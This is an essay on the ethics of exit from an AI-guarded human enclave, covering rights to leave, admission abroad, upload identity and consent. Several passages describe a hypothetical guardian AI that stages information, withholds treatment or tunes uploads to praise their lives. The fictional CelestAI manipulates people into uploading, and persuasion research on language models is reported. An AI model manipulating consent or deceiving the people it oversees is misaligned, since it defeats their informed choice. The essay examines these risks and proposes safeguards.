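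Isolated people who hide from loggers may know a good deal about them, sometimes from massacres their grandparents survived. That alone is reason to respect their refusal of contact. But they cannot have rejected antibiotics if they have never heard of them, so their isolation does not show that they prefer it to everything outside. Outsiders can hardly explain antibiotics to them without making the contact they refuse, and nobody can undo that contact.

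This is much less of a problem for an enclave, because a guardian could tell people about the outside without infecting them. The guardian would therefore need another reason to keep them ignorant, such as the fear that outsiders would change their values, which is the reason for the firewalls in *Stratified Utopia*. Persuasion by a superintelligence is a real danger because it could undermine an inhabitant's consent to leaving, but withholding information about the outside would not make her choice to stay any better informed.

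A right of re-entry would give people who never leave their best chance of knowing what they are turning down. If a hundred inhabitants could spend a year outside and then come home, their neighbors could ask people they had known all their lives what they ate, whom they talked to and whether they were lonely. The guardian or its allies could still stage what the visitors saw, and someone who came back with a transformed mind might no longer be a reliable guide to how an ordinary person would feel.

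### A government whose main job is to guard the exits

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander imagined an authority that would supply much of what these critics ask for. In *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014), a wizard reveals a huge archipelago and gives a free ship to any group large enough to start a colony. Each community can be as strict or as permissive as it likes. A united government, UniGov, oversees them all. It prevents wars, limits pollution that crosses borders, and stops communities from broadcasting to others that don't want to listen.

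UniGov's most important task is to protect children who turn out not to fit in. Alexander's example is an atheist lesbian daughter of conservative Christians. She can walk into a UniGov embassy, ask to leave, and get a free flight to another island the next day. If her community blocks her way or threatens her family, UniGov destroys the community's city. UniGov also requires a class, which Roko borrowed for ELYSIUM, because a child might not know that she can leave or might feel too guilty to try. The capital admits anyone, so she always has somewhere to go.

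The archipelago provides knowledge, transport, a destination and safety from reprisals, and the daughter does not need to give its embassies a good reason for leaving. The one charge it allows is an extra tax, which someone might owe if they grew up on an island with high taxes and excellent schools, then moved away to avoid paying for them. Alexander suggests that this money could go to UniGov, so that the daughter would not have to support the community that oppressed her.

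The main criticism is that all this depends on an authority nobody controls. The LessWrong user EverythingWrongWithSSC asks who would command UniGov's army, teach its classes and write the curriculum. People on the islands pay taxes to UniGov but have no say in it. The critic adds that self-sufficient communities would have to be large, and that people might put up with oppression in whichever one made the goods they needed. A commenter replied that Alexander meant the archipelago as a model for judging whether real decisions move toward it or away from it, not as a plan.

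That is a fair defense of the essay, but an enclave would need an actual authority. unifixion's *Urgent Coordination Problems Require Narrow Mandates* suggests limiting such a body to one task, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency concentrates on nuclear weapons and power. That mandate would be narrower than that of Alexander's UniGov, which also regulates war, pollution, taxes and the raising of children. Inhabitants of an enclave could more easily notice if a guardian responsible only for the border started to interfere with their schools, but nobody could hold the guardian to its mandate. If the same guardian wrote the lesson about the outside, it could also keep most people at home without turning anyone back. It would be better to have outside AIs and returning inhabitants teach the class as well.

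Alexander doubts that many people would use their right to leave. Americans can move to another state by renting a room there, yet few do so for political reasons, and hardly any of those who threaten to move to Canada ever go. He attributes this to property, friends, family and jobs. So a low number of departures doesn't prove that anyone is preventing people from leaving. Checking what a person would need in order to leave, and whether she has it, is more informative.

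### A checklist for the enclave of one million

The table applies these requirements to one possible version of the enclave. Its border is open, and the guardian has never turned anyone back.

| What a person needs in order to leave | What this enclave provides | Is it enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of life outside | One lesson at age 16, written by the guardian | No, because she cannot check it against another source |
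| An upbringing that leaves the choice open | Good general schooling, but teachers describe leaving as a betrayal | Only in part |
| Property she can take with her | Free food, housing and medicine, none of it portable | No |
| A destination worth choosing | One town with breathable air, where ordinary humans can work and raise families | Yes, if she wants to move unchanged; it is no use to someone who wants to upload |
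| Room for others who want to go | 500 berths a year for 5,000 new applicants | No |
| Safety from reprisals | Her relatives keep their homes and medical care | Yes |
| Contact with those who stay | The guardian blocks all calls across the border | No, and this cost is one the guardian imposes |
| A chance to change her mind | No right of re-entry | No, if she could not have known beforehand what she was choosing |

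Under Kukathas's standard, all of these million people are free to leave. In practice, a healthy adult with no close family might be able to leave if she reached the front of the queue, but a mother of three probably could not. The guardian could fix most of this cheaply by adding ships, paying each person who leaves, allowing calls and letting people come back. The guardian might have less control over the town, which could stop accepting newcomers.

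## Would anyone outside take them in?

Suppose the one town where ordinary humans can live stops accepting newcomers. The guardian still opens the gate for anyone who asks, but there is nowhere they may go. Bauböck (2006), in *Free movement and the asymmetry between exit and entry*, compares this to living in a building where each room has its own guard and double doors connect the rooms. Your guard must give you a key to every door out of your room, but the key doesn't fit the doors into the other rooms. If the other guards keep those locked, you are still a prisoner.

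Human rights law has the same gap, since it gives everyone a right to leave any country but a right to enter only their own. In *Liberal toleration in Rawls's Law of Peoples*, Tan (1998) calls a right to emigrate without a matching right to immigrate "a facile right".

### Every door, or only one?

The philosopher Phillip Cole wants the law to treat leaving and entering alike, because nobody can emigrate unless both the state they leave and the state they enter let them cross the border. Critics reply that a state can let people leave by doing nothing, but has to act to let them in. In *Towards a Symmetrical World* (2006), Cole answers that this assumes borders are normally closed. If they are normally open, a state has to act to keep people out.

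Cole makes a similar reply to the fear that a sudden mass arrival could ruin a country. A mass departure could ruin one too, and poor countries are already losing doctors and nurses to rich ones. If the danger entitles a state to keep people out, it should also entitle a state to stop them from leaving. Cole would prefer to apply the present standard for emigration to immigration as well, so that states could restrict either one only in a grave emergency, as defined by international law.

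Christopher Heath Wellman, who argues against Cole in *Debating the Ethics of Immigration*, bases the difference between leaving and entering a state on freedom of association. As Sharp (2023) summarizes his argument in *The Right to Emigrate*, a husband who forces his wife to stay married violates her freedom not to associate with him, and a state that forces a citizen to stay violates the citizen's freedom in the same way. But Wellman thinks states have this freedom too, so they may refuse to associate with a newcomer. According to a review of his book with Cole, he thinks they may do so even if the newcomer would benefit enormously from joining.

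The political philosopher David Miller also uses marriage as a comparison in *Immigration: The Case for Limits*. The state may not stop people from marrying, but it doesn't have to find anyone a spouse, and many people never get an offer. Similarly, a right to leave doesn't oblige any particular country to let a person in. Miller admits that the right would have no value if no state ever admitted anybody, so his comparison assumes that most people who want to move would get at least one offer. In *Is there a human right to immigrate?*, Miller (2015) likewise treats the right to leave as satisfied if at least one other place does not bar entry.

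Cole wants every state to admit people who leave another, while Miller requires only that one state does. This difference matters a great deal in a world of about 200 states, but it might not matter to an enclave with only one civilization outside it. Miller's discussion of private clubs suggests that such a civilization would have a duty to admit people. A tennis club may stop at 100 members without giving a reason, because anyone it rejects can join another club or start one. If it occupied the only suitable land within 50 miles, Miller thinks it might have to take more members, up to a reasonable total. A civilization that held all the land and energy beyond the border would be in the same position as the club with the only suitable land, and admission to it would matter far more than admission to a tennis club.

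Cole's symmetry could be a problem for the enclave, which might have to admit AIs and enhanced people in return. Bauböck explains why arrivals can be more dangerous than departures. If more than half of country A moved to country B and became the majority there, those left in A could still govern themselves, but B would have to deny the newcomers citizenship or let them take over. A few thousand superintelligences could likewise dominate the enclave, whereas a million humans could not dominate a civilization of trillions. The enclave therefore has a much better reason to keep outsiders out than they have to exclude its inhabitants. Cole could probably accept this, because he allows restrictions when a country's survival as a nation is at stake.

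If every outsider refuses to take the inhabitants, the guardian is not necessarily their captor. The inhabitants are like the blockaded islanders, and the outsiders are like the navy. But a guardian that helped divide up the land outside and left none for people who might want to leave would share the blame.

### Nozick's test for admission

In the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick works out what would happen if nobody had to stay anywhere or take anyone in. He asks the reader to imagine a world to live in and to fill it with any people she likes. Everyone in it has the same power, so anyone may leave for a world she imagines. Nozick calls a world an "association" if everyone may leave and an "east-berlin" if some people may not. An association is stable if no member can imagine another lasting association that she would rather join.

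No stable association could have a monarch who exploits everyone else, because the others would leave together for a world just like it without the monarch. Members deciding whether to stay with someone are in effect deciding whether to admit her to a world they already share, since both choices depend on whether they are better off with her. No association will therefore admit a person who takes more than she gives. Nozick measures what she takes by what the members give up for her, not by what she gains from joining. Associations also compete for useful members, so each person ends up receiving her marginal contribution, the amount her presence adds.

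Suppose 1,000 superintelligences form an association that produces 1,000,000 units of value a year. An unenhanced woman from the enclave asks to join. She would need land, air and energy that the members could otherwise use to make 2 units. They already do everything she can do, and do it better, so she adds nothing. Admitting her would leave them 999,998 units to share instead of 1,000,000, so they turn her down. Even if 500 associations were competing for members, each would offer her at most what she adds, which is zero, and she needs 2 units to live.

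The woman might be able to contribute something. Thompson argues that humans could produce things an acquisitive superintelligence wants, such as zinc, and that it would then have a reason to leave them enough resources to keep producing. If she could make something worth 3 units, the association would gain 1 by admitting her. But Thompson's humans already have resources, while she would be asking for a share of the members' resources. Thompson also applies this reasoning to humans enslaved by a superintelligence, because it would want them to stay productive. So being useful might get her admitted, but it wouldn't ensure that anyone treated her well.

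In Nozick's model, the woman always has somewhere to go, because she can create another world by imagining it, and fill it with people who would be glad to have her. He acknowledges that real people cannot do this, and that finding and reaching other communities is expensive. In the actual world, his framework consists of many communities that people can enter "if they are admitted". But the woman has possible companions, since other inhabitants may want to leave too. A nurse, a carpenter and a teacher would be very useful in a village of ordinary humans, though they add nothing to a society of superintelligences. They have no empty place to build a village, so they may need land more than admission to an existing community.

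### Gifts, endowments and enhancement

Generosity could still get the woman into the association. Nozick allows members to give away part of what they receive, so a single superintelligence could give her 2 of its 1,000 units, or 0.2% of its income, at no loss to the other 999. The whole association could instead agree to give every member an equal share, including her. She would then receive about 999 units, nearly all of them at the others' expense. Nozick points out that such a rule has to be unanimous, because anyone who disliked it could leave for an association without it. A single sponsor therefore seems more likely, but she would depend on its continued goodwill.

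Generosity could also run out as more people arrived. If the association took in 5,000 people a year, supporting the first year's arrivals would use 10,000 units a year, or 1% of its output. After ten years, supporting everyone who had arrived would use 10%.

An endowment would make her less dependent on kindness. If she owned something that yielded 5 units a year, she could pay the association 3 for resources that cost it 2, and keep the remaining 2. The members would gain 1 unit a year by admitting her, even if she did no useful work. Moravec's severance payment could serve as the endowment.

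She could also enhance herself before applying, so that she had something to contribute. This doesn't help someone who wants to leave unchanged, and it might not be enough for someone willing to change. If the resources she used could instead run another superintelligence that produced 100 units, the members would lose out by admitting her unless she produced at least 100 herself.

The rules on the two sides of the border could also combine to keep her in. If the enclave banned enhancement, as the Exodus Accord does on Earth, and the outside civilization admitted only people who were already enhanced, nobody could qualify without breaking the enclave's law unless a clinic somewhere between the two offered enhancement.

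### What Moravec expected leavers to meet

Moravec thought that people who gave up their legal standing on Earth would face much worse than being turned away. He described their future in *The Age of Robots* and again in his 1999 book *Robot*, which Jim Fehlinger quoted on a mailing list in January 2001. Moravec calls these people "Exes", a name he also uses for robot companies that have lost their ties to Earth. Ex-humans have no mandatory laws to obey and redesign themselves as they please, in a solar system full of other minds, some of which may grow to the size of planets.

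Large Exes may absorb smaller ones. An Ex that falls behind its neighbors, as a human who left Earth late might, is likely to be "eaten", meaning that a stronger Ex takes its space, matter, energy and useful thoughts. Some ex-humans might spend their severance pay on fast starships and hope to be "morsels too tiny to be worth pursuit". Others might negotiate the terms of their absorption in advance, which he compares to Faust inviting bids for his soul.

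In such a place, an endowment could harm its owner as much as help her. The woman's property would be a reason to admit her, but an Ex strong enough to rob her of all 5 units would have no reason to settle for 3 in rent.

Moravec's *The Age of Robots* predicts that Exes would have the foresight to settle most conflicts by compromise or merger rather than fight constantly, and that ex-humans would probably remain decent. Exes could remember their dealings with billions of others, so those with a reputation for honesty would find partners more easily than cheats. On the mailing list, Samantha Atkins objected that the quoted passages did not describe Exes lying in wait for newcomers and left room for agreements and contracts. Atkins thought the situation resembled many periods of human history, when people often lost everything they owned but usually not their lives.

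All of this is conjecture, but the argument from reputation seems weakest for the people who most need protection. A newcomer with no friends and little to trade could disappear without anyone noticing. She would be safer if the guardian kept track of everyone who left and told other Exes what had happened to them.

### A share that nobody can sign away

Some writers would give people a permanent share of the resources outside. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario of a future that goes well, ends with people holding lasting property rights over parts of the cosmos. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality*, an essay from July 2026, objects that these holdings reflect people's wealth before AGI, that some people buy up other people's galaxies, and that a permanent underclass remains, although even its members are rich by 2026 standards. It still counts the scenario as a whole among the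 best futures one could realistically expect.

Someone who only wants to leave the enclave needs enough to live on, not a whole galaxy, and a small share would provide that if she could be sure of keeping it. The right to sell is a danger because a grandfather who sold his galaxy might leave his descendants with nothing to take with them. *On Owning Galaxies*, another online essay, warns that an AI which nominally respected property could still find a legally binding way to make humans sign it all away. *Dos Capital* doubts that property rights would survive on such a scale, since they are not always secure even on Earth. A reader replying to *On Owning Galaxies* argues that the survival of property rights is one possibility among many, because AIs might keep following their companies' instructions as intended.

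Making the share inalienable would prevent people from signing it away. *Against Coercion* (2026) proposes that AIs hold this kind of legal title to the computing power they need and to their own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. They could not lose this title, just as a human cannot lose the right to bodily integrity. An uploaded person would need the same protection, since she too would exist as data on a machine that somebody else might own. She could spend all the income from her share but could not sell the share itself.

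*Against Coercion* expects AIs to uphold these rights and join forces against any AI that tried to take over, because each would want protection from the others. This gives the strong a reason to protect one another. They would have less reason to act when one of them robbed someone weak, such as an uploaded schoolteacher, unless they feared being next or the law protected the weak too.

### What the guardian would have to supply

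To give its inhabitants somewhere to go, a guardian would first have to secure their entry. It might not be able to make independent AIs accept them, but it could negotiate places with several hosts or reserve a second territory itself. That territory could be an empty habitat with air and farmland for people leaving unchanged, or computers that no host controlled for uploads. For anyone who wanted to join the outside civilization, the guardian would still need to find at least one willing host.

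Entry is worth little without legal standing. Miller notes that a state which admitted all immigrants and then put them in rat-infested dungeons would not be respecting a right to immigrate. He suggests that the new society must at least protect their other human rights. For an upload, these would have to include protection against anyone who wanted to copy, edit or delete her. Bauböck adds that temporary workers whom a country keeps asking to stay eventually gain a claim to remain, because it has become their home. By that reasoning, a sponsor that had housed a woman for 20 years could not simply turn her out.

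She would also need an income and someone able to defend it. The guardian could give her an inalienable share as income and refuse to deal with any AI that harmed people who had left. But she would still be under the guardian's protection, much as Yudkowsky's travelers could never settle beyond the Sysop. To escape the guardian entirely, she would have to find another protector or live among the Exes without one.

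Re-entry is the easiest of these for the guardian to provide, because the guardian controls the enclave's border and needs no outsider's consent. It would also make the other arrangements safer. A woman with a cruel sponsor could leave and go home, but without re-entry she might only have exchanged one form of captivity for another. The enclave would have reason to be wary of anyone who returned with a mind far more powerful than its inhabitants'. It could ask her to return to ordinary human limits, if that were possible, or the guardian could give her a home just outside the border where her family could visit.

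## Would the person who uploads or enhances survive the change and truly consent to it?

An inhabitant of the enclave with an open border, enough money and a willing host could still fail to get out if her method of leaving kills her. If she moves away unchanged, she faces only the dangers of the journey. But uploading might replace her with a new person who has her memories, and extreme enhancement might do the same slowly.

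### Surviving an upload

In *Mind Uploading*, excerpted from a 2010 paper, the philosopher Chalmers (2014) divides the problem of survival into whether an upload would be conscious and whether it would be the same person as the original.

The answers may depend on how the person is uploaded. In destructive uploading, technicians freeze and slice a brain, record the neurons and connections in each slice, and load the data into a computer model. In gradual uploading, tiny machines each attach to a neuron, learn its behavior, and replace it, until no original neurons are left. Nondestructive uploading copies the brain and leaves it working.

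Functionalist theories hold that anything with the right causal organization can be conscious, while some other theories hold that only living tissue can. Chalmers defends functionalism by imagining a gradual upload in which each new part does exactly what the old neuron did. The patient's consciousness could vanish suddenly, fade away or remain. For it to vanish suddenly, replacing a single neuron would have to end all of her consciousness, which seems very unlikely. If it faded, she might at some stage see only in black and white but still insist that nothing had changed. Chalmers finds it hard to believe that a conscious being could be so wrong about its own experience, so he concludes that her consciousness would most likely remain.

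But her insistence that nothing has changed is not evidence, because the new parts are designed to produce the same speech as the old ones whether or not anything has changed. The argument instead depends on how implausible it would be for her to be mistaken. It also assumes that a computer can reproduce everything relevant that a neuron does.

Even a conscious upload might not be the person who was uploaded. Chalmers points out that a perfect twin would have the same kinds of experiences as he does, but if someone killed him and spared the twin, he would still be dead. He then gives two arguments about whether a man called Dave would survive uploading, and they reach opposite conclusions.

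Suppose a machine uploads Dave without harming him. The biological Dave keeps his friends and possessions, and the upload seems to be a copy. Destroying the biological Dave would hardly turn the copy into him, so destructive uploading seems to kill him. Now suppose that surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain each month for 100 months. It is hard to name a month in which he dies, so he seems to survive the process. Doing it in hours or seconds shouldn't make a difference in principle, and replacing everything at once would be destructive uploading.

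Chalmers leans toward thinking that Dave survives in both cases, but he would hesitate before undergoing destructive uploading himself. He is reasonably confident that people would survive gradual uploading. Philosophers disagree about a similar case, in which a machine destroys a person's body and builds an exact duplicate from new matter. In a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers, 38% accepted or leaned toward the view that the person survives, and 31% accepted or leaned toward the view that she dies.

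Whether an exit is worth having therefore depends partly on the method. If a guardian offers only slicing and scanning of the brain, many well-informed inhabitants could reasonably regard that exit as suicide, though some of them might accept gradual replacement.

### Whether identity is what matters

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit argued that what matters in survival is not identity but "relation R", the overlapping links of memory, intention and character that connect a person to someone in the future. Suppose surgeons put each half of a woman's brain into a new body, and both resulting people have her memories and character. If only one half had survived the operation, she would have survived too, and a second success can hardly be as bad as death. But she cannot be identical to both people, since they are two and she was one. Parfit concluded that what matters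 in survival can be preserved without identity.

On this view, an upload could give the woman everything she has reason to want from survival, even if it is not strictly her. Walker, in *Personal Identity and Uploading*, reaches a similar conclusion by distinguishing types from tokens. A novel is a type, and each printed copy is a token. Walker thinks uploading loses the token but saves the type, and that this may still be worthwhile. However, an inhabitant who wants to be there herself might find little comfort in the survival of her type.

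Susan Schneider, in *Artificial You* (2019), objects to the idea that a person is simply a pattern of information, because a pattern can exist in several places at once and a person cannot. She suggests that survival may also require a continuous path through space and time. A destructive upload breaks that path, since the brain stays in the clinic while data about it goes to a computer. She also thinks nobody yet knows whether silicon can support consciousness, and she wants tests before people risk their lives on it.

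Schneider's doubts extend to enhancement. A woman who replaced enough of her memories and habits of thought might cease to exist even if she never uploaded her mind. Chalmers replies that she would survive if each stage were psychologically continuous with the one before. But small changes can add up. If she kept 95% of her memories and traits each year and lost the rest at random, she would have about 8% of the original ones after 50 years. Ordinary life is somewhat similar, since a woman of 90 may have little in common with the child she was at five, and few people would say the child has died. Enhancement is more worrying mainly because it could change a person much faster.

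### Agar's wager

The philosopher Nicholas Agar thinks it would be irrational to upload even if it would probably work. In *Humanity's End* (2010), he adapts Pascal's wager, the argument that it is prudent to believe in God because the possible reward is so great. A person who uploads gains a longer and more capable life if uploads are conscious, but if they are not, she dies and a machine imitates her. If she refuses, she keeps a biological life, which by then should be long and healthy because medicine will have advanced too. Agar argues that the extra gain from uploading does not justify the risk of death.

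Neil Levy replied in 2011 that people cannot live by a rule against doing anything that might kill them, because too many ordinary actions carry some risk of death. He also thought uploading was less risky than Agar supposed.

Let p be the chance that a person survives uploading, U the value of her life as an upload, and B the value of the life she would otherwise have. If death counts as zero, uploading is the better bet only if pU is greater than B, or equivalently if p is greater than B/U. If her life as an upload would be worth twice as much as her life in the enclave, she needs a more than 50% chance of surviving. If it would be worth ten times as much, she needs more than 10%. If she is already dying, B is close to zero, so almost any chance of surviving is enough.

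Agar's wager against uploading is strongest for healthy people with good lives ahead of them, and it gives a dying person little reason to refuse. In an enclave, the guardian controls much of what people can expect from life if they don't upload. By withholding a treatment that could give everyone another 300 years, it could make uploading a sensible bet for people who would otherwise refuse.

### What brain emulation can do now

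In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) distinguish an emulation, which reproduces the internal causes of a brain's behavior, from a simulation, which only needs to reproduce the behavior. They imagine a language model trained on someone's diary. It could imitate her style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that was not in the diary, it would probably make one up. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it was missing.

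Nobody has yet faithfully emulated any animal's whole brain. The OpenWorm project worked with the 302 neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans*, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. The largest complete map so far comes from a male fruit fly. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced its publication in September 2026. The map covers the brain, optic lobes and nerve cord (Janelia's *Male CNS Connectome*) and contains over 166,000 neurons (Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*). Most of the other figures in the table come from Zanichelli and colleagues.

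| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped in detail | Activity recorded at one time | What models can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 302 | Whole nervous system, about ten times | About half the neurons | Reproduce basic behaviors in a simulated body |
| Larval zebrafish | About 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, with checking under way | About 80% of the brain | Predict some eye control and responses to moving scenes |
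| Fruit fly | About 139,000 in a female brain; over 166,000 in the male brain and nerve cord | Complete | Tens of thousands of neurons | Predict circuits for feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimeter, with about 120,000 neurons | About one million neurons | Simulate parts of the cortex with partly inferred wiring |
| Human | About 86 billion | One cubic millimeter, with about 16,000 cells, of which 104 are fully checked | Tiny areas, in patients | Test whether computers can handle the scale |

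The human sample is less than a millionth of the brain. Reconstructing a zebrafish neuron costs roughly $100, down from an estimated $16,500 per neuron for the first worm. Even at $100 each, reconstructing the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

A wiring map also omits much of what a working brain needs. Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that the map records how many connections join two neurons, but not exactly how strong those connections are or how long their signals take. One influential fly model gave every neuron the same properties.

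In March 2026, the head of the startup Eon Systems announced, "We've uploaded a fruit fly." A video showed a virtual fly walking, grooming and eating. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) is more cautious. It describes about 140,000 simplified neurons with roughly 50 million connections, and acknowledges that learning, hormonal changes and internal states such as hunger are largely missing. The model brain sends simple commands, such as "turn" or "go forward", to a virtual body whose controllers already have walking built in. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* objects that a short script could have produced much the same video by making the body groom when dusty, eat when it found sugar, and otherwise walk.

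Tuthill and three colleagues (2026) demonstrated in *The digital sphinx* how misleading such behavior can be. They connected a roundworm's wiring to the virtual body of a fly and trained an artificial network to translate the worm's signals into leg movements. The fly walked very realistically, even though worms have no legs.

A superintelligence might overcome today's technical limits, but people would still struggle to tell its uploads from imitations. Suppose a man in the enclave gets a call from his uploaded sister, who laughs at their old jokes and tells him she is happy. He could not tell from the call whether the guardian had emulated her brain or trained an imitation on her letters. Chalmers expects gradual uploading to convince most people, because their friends will still behave normally. He is probably right, but a good enough imitation would convince them too. Eon Systems' *Announcement*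 (2026) promises that a successful upload "should feel like you". Only the upload could report whether it does, and an imitation would give the same report.

### One copy goes and one stays

A nondestructive upload avoids Agar's gamble because the original person is still alive afterward, but that also makes it unclear whether she has left. Both Moravec and kh suggest splitting a person in this way. In kh's variation, from *When fooming, uphold the option to live in an AGI-free world*, people could each design a galaxy and invite friends to send a clone to live in it.

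Suppose a schoolteacher asks to leave the enclave of one million, and the guardian copies her. One woman wakes up in the outside civilization, while the other wakes up in the clinic and walks home, still inside the enclave.

If a person stays with her original body, the schoolteacher is still at home and somebody new is living outside. If Parfit is right, she has relation R to both women, so before the procedure she could reasonably look forward to it as a way of leaving. Afterward, though, the two women live separate lives, and the one at home experiences nothing that happens to the other. If she asks again to leave and the guardian replies that she has already gone, she is as confined as she was before the procedure.

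A second copy would not help the woman who stays behind. If copying were the only way out, she could be copied every year for 40 years, and there would be 40 women outside with her memories and one still at home, waiting to leave. Whichever theory of identity is correct, the one at home has not exercised her right of exit, so she must keep it.

*3. Uploading* proposes that an original and all her copies should share one vote and one set of human rights, so that nobody can gain power by multiplying. Sharing makes sense for votes, since 1,000 copies of one politician could otherwise take over a council. But two copies cannot share a right to leave, because a guardian can lock up one while the other goes free.

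In Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan* (2005), which Schneider discusses, Jake Sullivan has a dangerous brain condition and pays a company to copy his mind into an artificial body. The copy takes over his home and legal identity, while the original agrees to live out his days in a colony on the Moon. Doctors then cure him, and he wants his old life back. The company won't let him leave, so he is captive even though he consented earlier and his copy is free.

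The guardian could prevent this by destroying the original as soon as the copy was running. Parfit would think little was lost if the destruction was immediate. But if the woman in the clinic is awake, she may have changed her mind, and the guardian would be killing someone who wants to live. In *The Age of Robots*, the copy that stays would not complain, because the procedure makes it prefer staying. The schoolteacher could agree to this in advance, but she would be agreeing on behalf of someone who never gets the chance to object.

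### Choosing a life one cannot imagine

Even if uploading is safe and leaves no one behind, the schoolteacher may be unable to judge whether she wants it. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul imagines a person who has one chance to become a vampire. All her friends have done it and love it, but they tell her she cannot understand what it is like until she tries.

Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if a person can learn what it is like only by having it, such as tasting an unfamiliar fruit. It is personally transformative if it also changes what she cares about most. Having a child may do both, and uploading or multiplying one's memory probably would. The usual method of rational choice is to estimate how good and how likely each outcome is, then choose the option with the best average. Paul argues that this method fails here because the schoolteacher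 cannot work out what life as an upload would be worth to her, and because her standard for judging it would change too.

Elizabeth Harman replies that people can learn a good deal from others who have made the same choice. Parents' reports, for example, help people decide whether to have children. Uploads' reports are harder to use, because the process might have made them content. If the guardian adjusted every upload to love its new life, they would all sincerely recommend it, but their agreement would not count as evidence.

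Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), suggests giving weight to the values of both the present and the future self. Say the schoolteacher rates staying at 5 and uploading at 3, but would rate uploading at 9 once she had done it. With equal weights, uploading scores 6 and beats staying. If her present self gets three-quarters of the weight, uploading scores 4.5 and falls short. The result depends on the weights, and no fact about uploading settles what they should be. The method is also open to manipulation, since a guardian could raise the score by designing uploads to rate their lives at 10.

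Paul suggests asking instead whether the schoolteacher wants to discover what such a life is like and who she would become, which she can answer now. Elizabeth Barnes argues that a person can also reasonably refuse a transformation because she doesn't want to become someone with the values it would give her, even if she would enjoy it afterward. These replies suggest that ignorance of the new life need not invalidate consent. People marry, emigrate and have children without knowing how it will feel, and few people conclude that the state should forbid them. But the schoolteacher does need to know that she can't be sure how the new life will feel, and an adviser who promised that she would love it would be misleading her.

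A trial period could help, particularly with enhancement. A woman might try a much larger memory for a month and then return to normal. She would learn something, but perhaps less than expected, because her ordinary mind might not be able to retain or understand the experience. It is unclear which version of her should make the final decision. At the end of the month, the enhanced woman might refuse to go back, as most adults would refuse to become five years old again. If the clinic reversed the change anyway, it would be overriding a competent adult. If it didn't, the change would become permanent. She could agree beforehand to an automatic return followed by a free choice, but once enhanced, she might regard that agreement as a less wise person's mistake.

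Uploading is harder to try out. A destructive upload leaves no brain to go back to, unless the guardian can build a new one, which raises the same doubts about survival. With a nondestructive upload, the copy takes the trial, and the schoolteacher learns about it only from the copy's reports. She can't learn from any trial whether she would survive, because the upload would remember being her whether or not she had survived. A trial mainly shows whether the new life is pleasant, lonely or dull.

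### Agreement under persuasion

In the novella *Friendship Is Optimal* (2012), by the pseudonymous writer Iceman, an AI may upload people only if they consent. A games company builds the AI, CelestAI, to run an online world based on the cartoon *My Little Pony*, with the goal of satisfying people's values "through friendship and ponies". She follows the consent rule and gets nearly everyone to agree by learning what each person wants and offering it at a well-chosen moment. As their friends leave and ordinary life decays, the people who remain have less and less reason to refuse.

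CelestAI's rule resembles the exit condition in reverse. It protects people only from being forced to leave, and it counts a "yes" as consent however CelestAI obtained it. Some of the people she uploads are ill or lonely, and plausibly better off afterward. That makes the story disturbing in a different way from one about a lying machine, because a reader may struggle to say what is wrong with any single conversation.

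Real systems are much less persuasive than CelestAI, but researchers have measured substantial effects. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 language models, and rated their agreement again. The conversations averaged about nine minutes, and the statements covered 707 issues.

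The researchers estimated that a model using the most persuasive combination of methods would shift people's views by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among those who had initially disagreed. Special training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%, and better instructions to the model by as much as 27%. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point. The most persuasive models made many factual claims, but the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. A month later, between 36% and 42% of a conversation's effect remained.

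A shift of 16 points on a political question is very different from a decision to give up one's body. People often have weak opinions about policy and lose nothing by changing them. The experiments also do not show that a superintelligence could persuade anybody of anything. Tailoring had so little effect that the results do not directly support CelestAI's main technique, although a nine-minute conversation with a stranger is a poor test of how well an AI could persuade someone it had known for decades.

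In another respect, the experiments may understate the danger. Most of the effect faded within a month, but someone who uploads destructively on the day she is persuaded has no later chance to reconsider. A guardian can also keep trying to persuade her. If an inhabitant had a 1% chance of agreeing each year, she would have about a 95% chance of agreeing at least once in 300 years. She would then be recorded as having consented, even though she had refused nearly every time she was asked.

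Consent can still be valid when an AI has influenced it. An AI might change her mind by telling her something true and important, such as that her illness has no cure in the enclave. A reasonable test is whether she would still agree after learning exactly how the AI had persuaded her. She might accept that it had told her about her illness, but she would probably object if it had waited until the week of her husband's funeral to bring up the subject.

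### Protecting the decision

kh's safeguards for people entering an AGI-free galaxy could apply to leaving an enclave as well, but they have serious limits. The version of a person from before AGI, whom kh would ideally consult, would be free of its influence but would know almost nothing about what it offers. People born in the enclave have no such earlier version. And an AI that undid earlier manipulation, as kh also asks, would have to decide which of a person's beliefs were really hers, which would give it another opportunity to manipulate her.

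Other safeguards would be easier to apply:

- The enclave could record what each adult thinks about uploading before she first talks to an outside AI. A large change later would be a reason to look more closely at how it came about. It should not be a veto, since people have a right to change their minds between 18 and 80.
- She could have to confirm her decision twice, six months apart, without any contact with the AI in between. This would let some of the effect of persuasion fade. It would do little about an AI that had shaped her attitudes since childhood, and a dying person might not have six months.
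- The guardian could offer gradual or reversible methods first, and keep the frozen brain after a destructive upload if the method allowed it. Chalmers compares reviving a preserved brain to waking someone from a coma. But if the upload were still running, revival would produce two people with a claim to the same life.
- AIs that gain nothing from her departure could check the method and the advice she received. They could detect lies about the procedure and perhaps expose an imitation, but they could not measure consciousness directly, and the inhabitants would have to trust them too.

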